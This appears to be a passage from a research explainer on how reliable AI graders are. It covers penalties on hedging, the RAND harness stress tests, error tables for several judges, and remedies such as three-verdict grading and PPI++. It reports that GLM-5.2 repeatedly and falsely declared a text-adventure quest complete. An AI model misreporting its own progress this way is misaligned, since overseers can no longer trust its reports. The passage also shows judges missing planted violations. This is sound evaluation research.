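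The regression would miss a bias that human raters share with the grader. If the raters also mark down hedges, b3 will be close to zero no matter how unfair the penalty is. Labelers who have an answer key and a written rule are a better reference than raters who give their opinion.

The equation above can also hide errors that cancel out. If the grader wrongly rejects ten of 50 good cautious outputs and wrongly accepts ten of 50 bad ones, it passes 50 in total, the same number as people do, so b3 does not reflect these errors. To detect them, the researcher has to predict the grader's verdict from the human verdict and the style together, which amounts to estimating both gaps. *Skewed Score* uses only simulated data, so it demonstrates the method but does not measure how biased any real grader is.

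### Stress tests with the Judge Reliability Harness

The regression needs people to score many outputs, but some other checks can be mostly automated. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organization RAND that generates most of its test cases automatically. The tool changes an output in a known way and checks whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. One test rewrites a response so that its correct label flips. Others alter only the spacing, wording or length, or submit the same item again. For agents, the tool edits a transcript to add a violation or to make it comply with the rubric. People can accept, correct or reject each generated case.

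That review matters most for agents. Reviewers changed only 2 of the 16 transcripts meant to comply, but 14 of the 16 meant to contain a violation, partly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits.

The agent tests can reveal errors in both directions:

| Judge | Violations missed (of 16) | Compliant transcripts rejected (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
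| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall accuracy, 81%, but Claude was too lenient and Gemini was too strict. A missed violation is a false positive here, though the paper calls it a false negative. The samples are small, and a 95% interval for Claude's miss rate (5 in 16) is about 14% to 56%.

The harness would catch a judge that can't distinguish good outputs from bad, scores the same output inconsistently, or changes its scores when only the layout changes. On HarmBench, the judges averaged 50% to 62% after changes to spacing and indentation, and 72% after paraphrasing.

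The standard tests would not reliably catch a penalty on caution, because none of them adds a hedge or replaces an answer with a justified abstention. A judge that marks every abstention wrong would pass the consistency tests on those items, because it would give the same verdict after a change in spacing or wording. The code is open source, so a developer could add a test that inserts a hedge and expects the same verdict. But that test alone could miss the opposite error, because a judge that ignores everything except the direct part of an answer could pass it while accepting a useless request for confirmation.

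Dev and colleagues argue that the field needs more reliable graders rather than more complex ones. Their results give this some support, since Llama 4 Maverick did as well as any other judge on the agent tests and cost the least.

### Choosing a remedy

A corrected average doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can't repair a training reward. A developer who trains on the grader's scores has to change the grader, its rule or both. The correction also fails when the rule gives no credit for a justified abstention. For those outputs q1 is 0, and if the grader also fails every bad output, J is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The raw scores then contain no information about which abstentions were justified.

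Rewriting the rubric is the easiest remedy, and it suits a judge that misapplies a vague instruction. "Ignore expressions of uncertainty when the answer is otherwise complete" is easier to apply than "reward helpful answers". But the new wording could make the judge more lenient in general. Shah and colleagues saw something similar when they gave judges an incomplete record of which standards had been replaced. With the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 1 of 24 outdated citations that the record omitted, compared with 23 of 24 when given only the documents. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models, but it also brought back false alarms. A developer who rewrites a rubric should therefore rerun all four groups of planted cases. Testing a paraphrase of the old rubric also helps, because part of any change may come from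 rewording alone.

Separating "abstained" from "wrong" is the right remedy when binary grading is the problem. A benchmark that reports the two separately lets readers choose their own penalty for errors. It can also change what a test appears to show about a model. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had the model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure until it declared its quest complete or impossible, won, or ran out of moves. A second model translated its messages into verdicts. Bronder then added a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four games again, ten times each:

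| Outcome | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Declared complete | 22 | 7 |
| Declared impossible | 16 | 0 |
| Declared incomplete | not available | 28 |
| Ran out of moves | 2 | 5 |

Every declaration of "complete" was false, because the game ends automatically when a player succeeds. With only two verdicts, the test made the model look overconfident in almost every game. Some of this apparent overconfidence came from the translation, which had to use "impossible" whenever "complete" did not apply.

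The result comes from one model in one artificial game, and it doesn't show that the model used the new verdict, "Incomplete", well. That verdict could never be marked wrong, so it was the safest choice. A benchmark with a third category needs planted cases in which abstaining is a mistake. The grader also has to recognize answers that belong in that category. In one of Bronder's games, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the software recorded that the player had stopped and declared success with 75% confidence.

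Changing the judge makes sense when a clear rubric hasn't closed the gap. Every candidate can grade the same planted cases, so the comparison needs no new labels. Price is a poor guide to the choice, and so is overall accuracy, as the agent tests with Claude and Gemini show. A panel of judges often adds less than its size suggests. In the RAND tests, the best panel of three was no more accurate than the best single judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If all the judges penalize hedging, a majority vote will preserve the bias.

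Human review costs the most per output of any remedy, but people don't have to review every output. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, and that accuracy is below about 85%, estimating a model's score from the human labels alone is better than using the same labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the two invented models. These margins are calculated from the variance formulas, assuming that people label 280 randomly chosen outputs from each model and that the grader scores a very large number.

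| Method | Cautious model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.4 | ±5.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.2 | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 | ±2.9 |

The grader is so unreliable on the cautious model that the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the grader. PPI++ does best for both models because it uses the human labels directly and relies on the grader's scores only to the extent that they improve the estimate.

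Reviewing only the rejected outputs saves work but biases scores upward. For every 100 outputs from the cautious model, the grader rejects 41, including 14 good ones. A person who reviewed all 41 would restore those 14 but miss the 3 bad outputs that the grader passed. The score would rise from 59% to 73%, 3 points above the true rate. If only the cautious model's rejections were reviewed, its lead over the direct model would grow from the true 5 points to about 8. Reviewers should also check a random sample of passes and apply the same procedure to every model.
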